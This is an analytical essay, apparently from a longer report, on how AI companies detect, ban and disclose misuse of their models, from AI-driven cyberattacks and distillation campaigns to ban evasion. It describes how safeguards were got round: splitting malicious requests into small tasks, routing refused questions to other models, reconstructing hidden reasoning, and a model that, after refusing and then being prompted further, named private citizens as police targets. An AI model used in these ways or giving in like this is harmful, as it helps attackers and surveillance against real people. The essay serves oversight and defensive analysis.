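Google's conclusions have changed the most. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains to malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. In February 2026, the group again wrote mainly about productivity gains and, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, said state-backed hackers had not yet achieved a "paradigm shift".

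Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that by September, Google's investigators had found a suspected criminal whose AI agents helped plan and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. The investigators had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack on real targets.

Two months later they found one that automated much of the process. An unprotected server held a system called exploit_agent, which its operator had connected to several AI models. When a software maker released a security fix, the system compared the old code with the new to find the flaw, wrote an attack and launched it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) adds that the server held stolen data and Russian comments, including one that called the system a pilot. The operator seemed interested in French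 media, entertainment and education websites.

Some of the coverage overstated the finding. The headline of Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* suggests an attack without human involvement. But Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google distinguished this case, in which AI found and exploited the flaws by itself, from an intrusion that is autonomous at every stage. Google expects fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

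### Why the companies' conclusions differ

Part of the difference comes from the dates. Google reported no "paradigm shift" in February 2026 but described AI that attacks without a person in November, after agents had become much more capable. But dates cannot explain why OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in autumn 2025. Anthropic had published the GTG-2002 case in August, about six weeks before OpenAI's October report, and had detected the espionage campaign in mid-September.

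In September 2026, Google and Anthropic also seemed to contradict each other. Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks, while Anthropic described operations in which agents worked for hours or days with minimal supervision, breaking into several victims' systems in parallel.

Differences between the models probably explain less. Help Net Security describes a Chinese espionage group that used Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex for the same jobs, including writing attack scripts. exploit_agent also worked with several models. Attackers may have preferred Claude Code in 2025 because it was a popular coding agent. The reports do not give the share of malicious accounts at each company that hand work to agents, which a proper comparison would require.

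What each company finds also depends on what it can see. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly see their own customers' activity. Google also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for victims, so it can find an operation whichever model the attackers used.

Most of the disagreement comes from different definitions. OpenAI's 2025 conclusion was about whether attackers had gained a new ability, while Anthropic's was about whether people or AI did the work. An AI agent can do nearly all the work in an attack even when the type of attack is very old.

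The three companies largely agree on OpenAI's question. Anthropic found stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing in its 2026 cases, but no technique entirely new to defenders. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said attackers were mostly still going after known problems, "just with much greater speed and scale".

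OpenAI's description also fits most of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned, since two-thirds used Claude to write malware and about one in fifteen used it to move through a network. The September cases are at the other end of the range, and Anthropic says it chose them because they were notable and new.

The word "autonomous" causes similar confusion. In Anthropic's most autonomous cases, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and deciding how to make money. Such operations would not be fully autonomous under Google's wording, so both companies' statements from September 2026 can be true.

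Still, the extra speed from AI can amount to a new ability for one person. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist then combined the stolen records with older leaks to build a search engine where people linked to a political movement could be looked up by name. Each step used a known kind of attack or ordinary programming, but one person could not easily have done all of it before.

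OpenAI's 2025 statement also needs qualifying because attackers now use AI to find previously unknown flaws. Even if the type of attack is familiar, defenders have no patch to install for these flaws. The Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 had agents search security products for them around the clock. The group confirmed several in its own laboratory, and one of its workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

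Attacks in which AI acts more autonomously are not always more harmful. Anthropic says that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it reported. Agents reduce the effort an attack takes, so attackers can go after victims who were previously not worth it, but the damage to each victim depends mostly on what the attacker gains access to.

### How findings reach the safeguards

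After the GTG-2002 case, Anthropic began building a classifier for that kind of extortion, along with a second detection method for its routine enforcement. After the Central African radio case, it built automated detectors for the operators' behavior. This is harder than patching a jailbreak, because a patch can use thousands of machine-written variants of one trick, while an investigation produces a single operation made up largely of requests that are harmless on their own.

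Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic used the study of banned accounts to expand its classifiers and probes (small detectors that read a model's internal signals) to cover techniques that high-risk accounts tended to use. Anthropic was also developing signals for agents that carry out many steps or change plans by themselves, behaviours that ATT&CK does not describe.

Lateral movement was the strongest single sign of a high-risk account, but 93.5% of the banned accounts never used Claude for it, so a detector that relied on it would miss nearly all of them. It would also flag security testers, who move through networks with the owner's permission. Anthropic lets defenders continue this kind of work through its Cyber Verification Program, and on its most capable models it blocks clearer cases of misuse such as ransomware. Lateral movement will also become a less useful sign if more ordinary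 attackers start to use agents inside networks, as Guru and colleagues expect.

Anthropic found no use of its Fable or Mythos models in the cyber operations it reported in September 2026. It says the models' safeguards greatly limit harmful cyber work, which may be why. But Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the period, and attackers could get what they needed from older models with weaker safeguards. One Chinese AI company gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and switched to these older models, so some of the misuse that the new safeguards block has probably moved elsewhere.

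Google can also build defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. After the November findings, it disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to misuse, strengthened Gemini's safeguards and added detection rules for ARTEX, a free attack framework that the FBI had warned about that month. The rules look for ARTEX's activity in the networks of Google's security customers, so they can work even if the attacker is running an open-weight model. They work partly because current attack frameworks are easy to notice. Infosecurity Magazine reports that attackers give up stealth for speed, and Google expects later versions to be harder to detect.

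## Does banning accounts stop the people behind them?

Banning accounts stops some people, but well-organised groups often return within days or weeks, or switch to another company's model. This is partly because one person may hold dozens of accounts, use a stolen one, or share one with strangers. How much a ban achieves therefore depends on how difficult or expensive it is to replace the account, and on how much the person can do with the new one before the company notices.

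### What a ban takes away

A banned person loses access to the model, anything the provider stored for them, and the identity they signed up with, which can take some effort to obtain. Iranian propaganda workers needed foreign phone numbers and VPNs (services that hide a user's location) to register for Claude, because Anthropic blocks access from Iran.

People who run long operations often keep their instructions outside the AI service, so losing the work stored in a banned account disrupts them less. Anthropic describes an influence operation that it links to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operators kept their standing orders in a file on their own platform and reused them across hundreds of sessions. They could give the same file to another model.

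Banned users also keep their skills and whatever they have already built. A consultant in Mali used a single Claude subscription to engineer a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, which ended the consultant's design work on Claude, but the platform was already running in Mali on local models. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write rocket guidance software had also built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude.

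### Closing a cluster of accounts

Closing one account does little if the same person has others. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Banning a single account would have removed about 3% of that capacity and warned the operator that they had been noticed. Investigators therefore have a reason to find all the linked accounts before closing any, although the misuse continues in the meantime.

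Payment details, sign-up patterns, shared servers and shared prompts can link accounts. OpenAI connected a group of Korean-language accounts partly because many were active in the same narrow time windows, and each handled a different technical job. In another case, somebody registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly been used to send phishing messages.

One shared detail is weak evidence that two accounts belong to the same person. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, and an unrelated account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the same VPN server as a known attacker. Matching on the server alone would pick out about 10,000 unrelated accounts. If investigators also require a match on a second detail that only 1 in 10,000 unrelated accounts share, they should expect about one false match. That calculation assumes the two details are independent, and they often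 aren't. Two strangers who buy access from the same reseller may share both a server and the reseller's software.

Resellers also put many people behind one account. Anthropic found an account that looked like one user but relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, and one of them drafted a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Investigators traced the account's logins to proxies (machines that pass traffic on for others) that a banned group of accounts had also used. Closing a relay account cuts off all its customers, whatever each of them was doing.

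Cluster bans can also remove accounts that were never used for harm. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian team that was writing software for armed drones, and eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Its policy in such weapons cases was to ban every account it could link to the people involved. That makes sense when the same people hold all nine, since they could otherwise move the weapons work to another account. It would be harsh on a colleague whose account was linked only by a shared office connection.

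### Who came back

In October 2024, OpenAI reported a covert influence operation it called Stop News, which originated in Russia and appeared to be the work of a marketing company. A year later, OpenAI reported that the operators were back on ChatGPT, writing for websites that posed as the same African and British news outlets as before. They now used ChatGPT mostly for text, including scripts for short videos, and made few images with it. They produced the videos with other companies' tools, and an artificial newsreader was praising Russia on TikTok in January 2025, about three months after OpenAI's first report.

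The returning operation reached few people. Its main Africa-focused account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and its most popular video had 63,300 views. The ban may not be the reason, because the original operation may never have had much of an audience. OpenAI had based its rating of that operation's reach largely on apparent partnerships with British websites, which researchers later found were probably fictional.

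Exposure did change how the operators worked. VIGINUM, a French agency that tracks foreign influence campaigns, found that their use of AI-generated images fell sharply after OpenAI and Meta published reports on them. Scammers also adapt. One network asked ChatGPT to remove the long dashes from its text after people online began treating them as a sign of AI writing. Such changes make an operation harder to spot but don't reduce the harm it does.

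OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called A2Z in 2024, and Anthropic exposed another on Claude in 2025. Anthropic's report was detailed enough for OpenAI's investigators to link both to the same actor. The actor may have moved to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT, or may have used both from the start.

Some groups use several models from the start. The network of fake dating apps that Anthropic closed in 2026 used Claude for conversations, a small model from another company for suggested replies, and a third model for pictures. Such a group can replace one supplier without rebuilding everything.

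The quickest documented return after a ban involved a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists, covert access to leading American models. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, at the end of its investigation, and worked with partners to take down the relays that hid where the traffic came from. The platform's operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Meanwhile, the researchers kept reaching Claude through business customers whose conversations Anthropic does not retain.

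These cases cannot show how often banned people return. Companies report the returns they notice, and they cannot distinguish someone who gave up from someone who came back undetected. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts does not help either, because it covers what people did before they lost access.

### Working through stolen keys

Some attackers don't need their own account. Businesses connect their software to a model with an API key, a secret code the provider uses to identify which customer to charge. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at that customer's expense, and the activity will appear under the customer's account in the provider's records.

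Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, took several such keys during break-ins in 2026. They used one for roughly three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity-checking company and continue an attack on a non-profit. The French-speaking activist who attacked political organisations that spring ran the whole month-long campaign on stolen keys. The activist's software searched public code packages for exposed keys, checked which ones worked, and switched between them so that its traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic.

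When attackers use stolen credentials, the account belongs to a victim, so a ban is the wrong remedy. The provider can cancel a stolen key, but this also stops the owner's software until the owner installs a new key, and the thief may have other keys. Anthropic also found malware that stays on the victim's computer and sends the attackers each new login, so resetting the account doesn't help until someone removes the malware. Customers can limit the damage by capping their spending and replacing keys regularly, and they are well placed to notice unexplained charges.

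Anthropic says all of these keys came from its customers' systems and that nobody broke into its own. One Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI company's testing system into revealing its keys, then used similar methods against about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed.

### The Alibaba campaign

The largest known test of account bans involves distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of covertly distilling Claude through fake accounts. It says that operators affiliated with Alibaba ran the largest campaign it has ever measured, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to get Claude's step-by-step reasoning for training their Qwen models. According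 to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the accounts all used one fixed prompt to extract the reasoning, which let Anthropic attribute them to a single effort.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks, conventional weapons development*. Outsiders cannot inspect the account records. Two days before Anthropic's report, US agencies including the FBI named Alibaba among six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. Their statement supports the accusation, though the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the models' developers.

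Anthropic says that more than 3,500 fake accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the campaign's peak, or about 860 each. The whole campaign used more accounts than that, so dividing its 151 million exchanges by 3,500 would overstate how long each account ran. Anthropic describes two main pools of accounts, the first of which had nearly 5,000. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba "quickly shifted" its traffic to the second.

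An earlier count gives a better idea of how long the accounts lasted. In *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Freifeld (2026) reported on a letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 1,150 per account. At the peak rate of 860 a day, an account would have reached that total in a little over a day. If instead about 3,500 accounts were active at any time, the operators would have replaced them all roughly every six days (45 days × 3,500 / 25,000 = 6.3).

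The average account probably worked for between a day and a week. Both estimates use a figure from the later peak, and an account can also stop working because a stolen payment card fails or a reseller drops it. Still, they fit a company that was closing individual accounts fairly quickly but not keeping up with their replacements.

The campaign appears to have grown in the meantime. The earlier count averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. If the later total includes all 28.8 million of those exchanges, at least 122 million came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Alibaba may have more than tripled its traffic, or Anthropic may have missed much of the earlier traffic and attributed it to Alibaba only later. Neither possibility is good evidence that the bans worked.

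Bans had not discouraged other companies either. In its first disclosure, in February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Tom's Hardware reported. All three appear again in the September report. Moonshot had used hundreds of accounts before February and later used a network of 5,380. MiniMax's campaign had adjusted quickly, moving nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

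Distillation is also hard to stop with bans because the copier keeps everything collected before the ban. In Anthropic's own experiments, a developer could make significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns gathered. By that measure, the bans came too late to keep Claude's abilities from Alibaba, even if each account lasted only a day.

### Making a ban last

A returning user pays roughly c / n per exchange, where c is the cost of a replacement account and n is the number of exchanges it provides before it closes. If a fake account costs $20, each exchange costs about a twentieth of a cent at 43,000 exchanges per account and 1.7 cents at 1,150. At $20 each, the 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's letter would have cost $500,000, which Alibaba could easily afford. Faster detection raises the price per exchange by lowering n, while most measures meant to make bans last do so by raising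 c.

Identity checks are the most direct of these. When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, they can require the user to prove who they are, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail. If a check raised the cost of an account from $20 to $200, 25,000 accounts would cost $5 million instead of $500,000.

Criminals can already get around checks on new accounts. The group that targeted the AI companies also ran software that opened accounts on financial exchanges and marketplaces, solved the tests meant to keep out bots, completed automated identity steps and saved the verified accounts for later. It also set up fake verification pages that passed a real person's details to the genuine service and then captured the approved session. These attacks were on other companies' checks, but the methods are not specific to finance.

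The checks also burden ordinary users, who have to give identity documents to an AI company. A journalist who uses a VPN for safety may look much like someone evading a ban, and someone in Tehran who wants help with homework fails the same check as a propaganda office. To judge whether the checks are worthwhile, you would need to know how many people they wrongly lock out as well as how many fake accounts they stop. For advanced biology, Anthropic now argues that only vetted users should have access.

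**Action against resellers** targets the supply of accounts. Anthropic tries to trace groups of proxy accounts to the organisation behind them, so that it can act against the organisation as well as individual accounts. This can catch misuse that nobody has investigated. Most of the dating-app network's accounts came through Chinese proxy services, and Anthropic says its general detection of account abuse often closes such accounts anyway.

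But new resellers are easy to set up. Anthropic says MiniMax created one through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax, and that the reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect customers' prompts and the models' answers. SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought logs of conversations with Claude from data vendors. A company can buy logs without having a Claude account, so banning its accounts wouldn't stop it from getting this data.

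Providers can also make each exchange less useful to anyone trying to copy the model. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Moonshot bypassed this by saving the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its reasoning, then opening a new session and having Claude turn it back into text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new business accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that Claude's reasoning depends on. Some honest developers also edit those parts, for instance to shorten a long conversation, and presumably now have to work differently.

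Sharing information between companies makes it harder for banned users to move to another provider. In 2026, OpenAI told Anthropic about users who had returned to OpenAI's service after a ban, and the tip led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing political posts for Kenya. OpenAI and Meta have also exchanged information about scam centres, which led to further bans. But each company still has to find the activity on its own service, and a group that changes its addresses and habits between providers may not match the shared details. An innocent user whose details are shared by mistake might also lose access to several services at once.

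Governments could impose penalties that a private company cannot, and Anthropic has asked for their help. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in Fortune that current US export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. For now, companies therefore rely mainly on bans and technical measures.

### Do cost and delay add up?

Defenders of bans can accept all of this and still argue that bans are useful without stopping everyone. In their view, each ban makes the attacker spend money and time, each new account gives the company another chance to catch them, and people with less money or patience give up.

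The cost of new accounts seems to matter least for the people in the published cases. Alibaba could pay, and the activist with stolen keys paid nothing. Cost also depends on volume. If each account gets n answers before it is banned, someone who needs N answers needs about N / n accounts. A company copying a model therefore needs thousands, while an amateur with 50 dangerous questions may need only one. A ban helps against the amateur only if the provider notices within the first few questions, so a ban that usually arrives after 1,000 exchanges would not interrupt that person.

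Companies have reported only short delays from bans, of days for the biology platform and apparently less for Alibaba. A few days could matter to an amateur who needs a model's guidance for weeks and has to start again with a new identity after each ban, but they matter little to a team that keeps its own files and has spare accounts ready. Published cases overrepresent such teams because companies write about persistent and notable groups. Bans may well work better on casual scammers who never appear in a report, but nobody has published figures that would show it.

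The best evidence for bans is that investigators can learn from banned users who come back. Anthropic kept watching the biology platform's operator after they returned, and learned more about how the service worked. It has also built detectors based on the habits of groups it expects to return, including the one in Bangladesh. If those detectors work, n should fall with each attempt.

In the same case, the biology platform's developer returned after the ban and changed the service to send biology questions to other, more permissive models. The developer also wrote a test that failed if a question Claude would normally refuse reached Claude. Anthropic's safeguards had made Claude a poor choice for that work, but at least one of the virus projects continued. How much the ban prevented depends on how much worse the other models were at biology.

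## Do the published reports show that the approach works?

The published reports only partly show that the approach works. They give good evidence that companies find serious misuse, weaker evidence that companies stop it, and very little evidence that stopping it reduces harm. Each claim needs its own evidence because a company can close every account it knows about while the people behind those accounts continue elsewhere.

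### Finding misuse, stopping it and reducing harm

Outsiders can check some of the findings. Anthropic found that text a user had produced with Claude matched a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa word for word. It also linked an account to the surveillance vendor S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. The user was building something that closely resembled a product in a leaked company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a scam in which people used ChatGPT to pose as lawyers. The FBI and at least one of the real law firms issued public warnings about the same scam. Outside evidence mostly confirms that an operation existed, but it rarely shows what the AI model contributed, because only the provider and the user have the conversations.

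The evidence that companies stop misuse is weaker, partly because of how they use the word "disrupted". In its section on weapons, Anthropic defines it as banning every account it could link to the people involved, which it says shut down the whole operation. Yet one of those cases is the Yemeni rocket group with the offline toolkit, which may have continued its work after losing access to Claude.

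Whether a ban prevents harm also depends on when it comes. Anthropic banned the S2T-linked account in June 2026, while the platform was still a pilot, and found no sign that anyone had used the later stages of the vendor's system against real people. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who used Claude to write articles, spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the ban came at least two months after the vote.

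Evidence on harm is the most limited because providers cannot see what happens in most operations after the material leaves their platform. Anthropic estimates the reach of influence campaigns with the six-category Breakout Scale, where Category One content stays within one community on one platform and higher categories mean wider exposure. It placed seven of the eight operations it rated in the lowest three categories.

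A low rating doesn't show that a ban prevented anything, since a lot of propaganda fails on its own. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and thought the popularity of the posting accounts was a main reason. To credit a ban with limiting an operation's reach, investigators would need to estimate how many people the operation would have reached without the ban.

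Scams raise the same problem. A group in Cambodia ran a fake dating agency that may have been targeting hundreds of victims at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI got those figures from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT and could not verify them. Even if accurate, the figures describe the scam before OpenAI banned the group, and the scammers could have continued with another model.

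The best evidence of reduced harm in Anthropic's report concerns its classifiers. In May 2026 the company found that a researcher had spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest available. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model would have given. Unlike most of the cases, this one includes an estimate of what would have happened without the safeguard, although the estimate is Anthropic's own.

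### The missing figures

Companies publish the cases they find interesting. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as "the most notable and novel", not typical. Its study of 832 banned accounts is broader, but includes only accounts with enough detail to assess. Neither collection can show how common misuse is or what share of it the company catches.

Careless people are also easier to catch than careful ones, so they are probably overrepresented in the published reports. Some of the scam workers in Cambodia gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. The Iranian propagandists who used VPNs to reach Claude repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation.

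The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 may be weak evidence that companies can catch people who try to hide. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that the Chinese state hackers may have wanted to be seen. She thought it odd that they would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own.

The reports also don't give a consistent figure for how long operations ran before the company acted, although readers can sometimes work out a minimum. The French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites registered their domains in mid-2025. On 11 September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anthropic cannot have closed the account before December, given the period its report covers, so the network ran for at least eleven more weeks. It published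 at least 8,913 articles in total. Anthropic says it disrupted the network "early", meaning before the sites had built a real audience.

Anthropic's figures for the network of fake dating apps cover two weeks in April 2026, when Claude handled about 2.36 million messages and the fake profiles talked with at least 25,000 people. Anthropic does not say when the network began using Claude, so the total number of victims could be much larger. Returning users are also hard to count.

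One search in the September report looked at 30 days of activity associated with what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. Because the search covered a fixed period and a defined group, it gives a better idea of how often such work appears than a selection of striking cases does. But it depends on Anthropic knowing which accounts belong to those institutions, and the company doesn't say how many of the efforts had that potential for harm.

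### What outside researchers said

Anthropic called the 2025 espionage campaign a "fundamental shift", but many security researchers found its report hard to assess. They complained mainly that it contained no indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' web domains or the digital fingerprints of their malicious files.

CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, who said the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. He found nothing in the report that defenders could act on. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without indicators, other organisations could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. The Stack contrasted the report with one from the security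 company Volexity five weeks earlier, which also described a suspected Chinese group using language models but included indicators.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements, but did not want to make them public. This is a reasonable way to protect likely targets that have agreements, but it doesn't help a small manufacturer without one or let independent researchers check the claims.

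Other critics doubted that AI had done as much as Anthropic claimed. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the report a "marketing stunt". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up, where the model had made things up and how often people had stepped in.

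Klein answered some of this in his interview with CyberScoop. He said that people had built the framework that ran the attacks, which was the hardest part, so the claim that AI did 80% to 90% of the work does not measure the effort people put in beforehand. People also reviewed the results of each stage before Claude began the next. He estimated that without AI the same work would have taken a team of about ten. He said he could not disclose all the evidence linking the group to China, but that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

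Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. His accusation is about motive, so it gives readers a reason to want independent checks, but it isn't evidence that the break-ins didn't happen.

Anthropic's next major report, which came out on 10 September 2026 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), has many more indicators. For several hacking groups, Anthropic lists the internet addresses their traffic came from, along with some domains or Telegram group numbers. For the dating apps, it gives domains, a proxy server's address, two software package names and ten of the apps' brand names.

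These largely answer Beaumont's and Murray's complaint for the cases they cover, because any organisation can now search its records for them. Some came late. Anthropic saw the dating network's proxy in April but published its address in September, when the operators may have already stopped using it. Defenders can still search old logs for the address to check for earlier attacks.

The indicators don't settle the questions Tentler and Easterly raised. A domain can help prove that an attack happened, but not that Claude planned it. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) notes that the September report includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, which Easterly had asked for. But Anthropic selected those snippets, so they cannot show how often its model failed or needed help. An outsider would need the logs, or at least a random sample of them, to find that out.

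### Estimating the cases nobody found

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, could let a company estimate how many cases it misses. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the population they caught the first time.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company's automated detectors find 200 cases of misuse in a year and outside tips lead it to 150, with 50 cases appearing in both lists. The detectors found 50 of the 150 cases in the tips, or one-third. If they also found one-third of all cases, the total is three times 200:

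N = (200 × 150) / 50 = 600

The detectors and tips together found 300 different cases (200 + 150 − 50), so both missed about 300 of the estimated 600. Random variation alone could move the estimated total by about 120 in either direction.

The calculation assumes that the two channels are independent, meaning that a case the detectors find is no more likely than any other to produce a tip. But both channels probably find careless people more easily. The table shows how the same results could come from a service with 1,000 cases.

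| | Careless users | Careful users | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cases | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Found by detectors | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Found through tips | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Found by both | 48 | 2 | 50 |

The company again has lists of 200 and 150 cases with 50 in common, so it again estimates a total of 600, which would mean 300 cases went unseen. But the real total is 1,000, so 700 went unseen. Nearly all the overlap comes from careless users, because both channels are good at finding them. This makes the overlap larger than it would be if every case were equally easy to find, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate.

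Real channels are likely to have this problem. Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators, who also turn what they learn into new detectors. The detectors then look for the kinds of misuse investigators already know about.

Bans can push the estimate the other way. If detectors lead the company to close an account quickly, outsiders have less to notice and may never send a tip. With an overlap of 25 instead of 50, the formula gives 1,200. A company that tried this method would need to correct for both effects and should treat the result as a rough guide.

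### Better ways to measure success

A company could measure its detection rate more directly by planting misuse. Trusted testers could open accounts as ordinary customers and imitate real operations without telling the investigators. If they ran 50 operations and the investigators caught 40, the detection rate for that kind of misuse would be about 80%. But with a small test, the investigators could catch all of 30 planted operations and still be missing up to about 10% of similar ones.

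The testers would also have to behave like real attackers. Anthropic describes an Iranian user who built surveillance malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the job into small web-development tasks over several sessions. A test with only blunt requests would make the company's defenses look much better than they are. Existing tests by government researchers are not a substitute, because they mainly measure whether a jailbreak gets past the classifiers, not whether anyone later notices the person using it.

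Anthropic already has some of the data for such a measurement, because its search of contractors' traffic after the classifier failure flagged exchanges from deliberate testing. Dividing the number of flagged test exchanges by the number of dangerous test exchanges in the records would give a detection rate.

Companies could also publish the median time from the first misuse to the ban. They would have to work out the start date from stored conversations, which is difficult if they delete most data after 30 days. An operation that began in January and was first flagged in June might appear only a month old. The figure would also leave out operations that the company never found, which may have run the longest.

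A return rate, such as the share of banned groups that the company sees again within 90 days, has a worse flaw, because the company could lower it by not looking for those groups. Planted accounts would help here too, if testers tried to come back after a ban and the company reported how long each new account lasted.

Outside auditors could check these figures and read logs that a company cannot publish. They could check whether the evidence in a sample of closed cases supports what the company wrote about them, which is close to what Tentler wanted. Finding missed cases would be harder, because if one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, a random sample of 10,000 would contain none about 90% of the time. Auditors would learn more by concentrating on conversations that the detectors nearly flagged, but they would then miss anything the detectors scored as completely harmless.

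Companies currently have a lot of discretion over what they disclose. Anthropic says it shares its findings with governments, partners and the public "when relevant", but it doesn't commit to any of these measures. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't require them to measure how much misuse they miss.

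### Reasons to publish, and the risks

Even without those figures, the reports can warn others. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they publish partly so that other companies and the public can recognise the same patterns. Anthropic also thinks AI companies can see things that governments cannot. In one case, a researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme had Claude help write progress reports that deliberately obscured which toxins and viruses were involved. Nobody reading the finished progress reports would have known, but Anthropic could see the researcher's instructions.

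Publishing also gives people common terms for what they find. MITRE has added the 2025 espionage campaign to its catalogue of attacks, so other investigators can compare new cases with it. The entry describes the group as a "likely China nexus" actor, which is more cautious than Anthropic's attribution to the Chinese state. OpenAI divides scams into the "ping" (making contact), the "zing" (stirring up emotion) and the "sting" (taking the money). Ordinary people can use these stages to recognise a scam whether or not AI wrote the messages.

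The reports also make companies somewhat more accountable by including failures. One user linked to China's security services asked Claude for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. In a related case, Claude did surveillance work over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. Outsiders would probably not have known about either failure if Anthropic had not disclosed it, but the company still decides which failures to include.

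Attackers can learn from the reports too. The September report describes how several groups organised their AI agents and what exposed some of them, including the nearly simultaneous articles on the fake news sites. Another operator could copy the methods and avoid the mistakes. Companies can limit this risk by giving the most sensitive details only to those who need them, as Anthropic did when it told Apple and Google how the dating apps had got through review.

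Publication can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries in its biology cases because the researchers were working scientists whom it did not accuse of intending harm. But it named the companies it believed were behind several influence and surveillance operations. Readers cannot see the account records used to support those accusations, so a mistaken one would be hard to disprove.

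Threat reports are also good publicity. WHDH notes that the September report came out while Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. According to The Stack, the company's head of security claimed in 2024 that its Opus model could find complex security flaws with trivial prompting. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, then pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix in the company's example. This doesn't show that the later reports are wrong, and outsiders have confirmed parts of them. But a company that benefits from attention has a reason to publish its most dramatic cases, even though a yearly table of detection rates and response times would be more useful for judging whether its safeguards work.

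## For which harms does a fix after the fact come too late?

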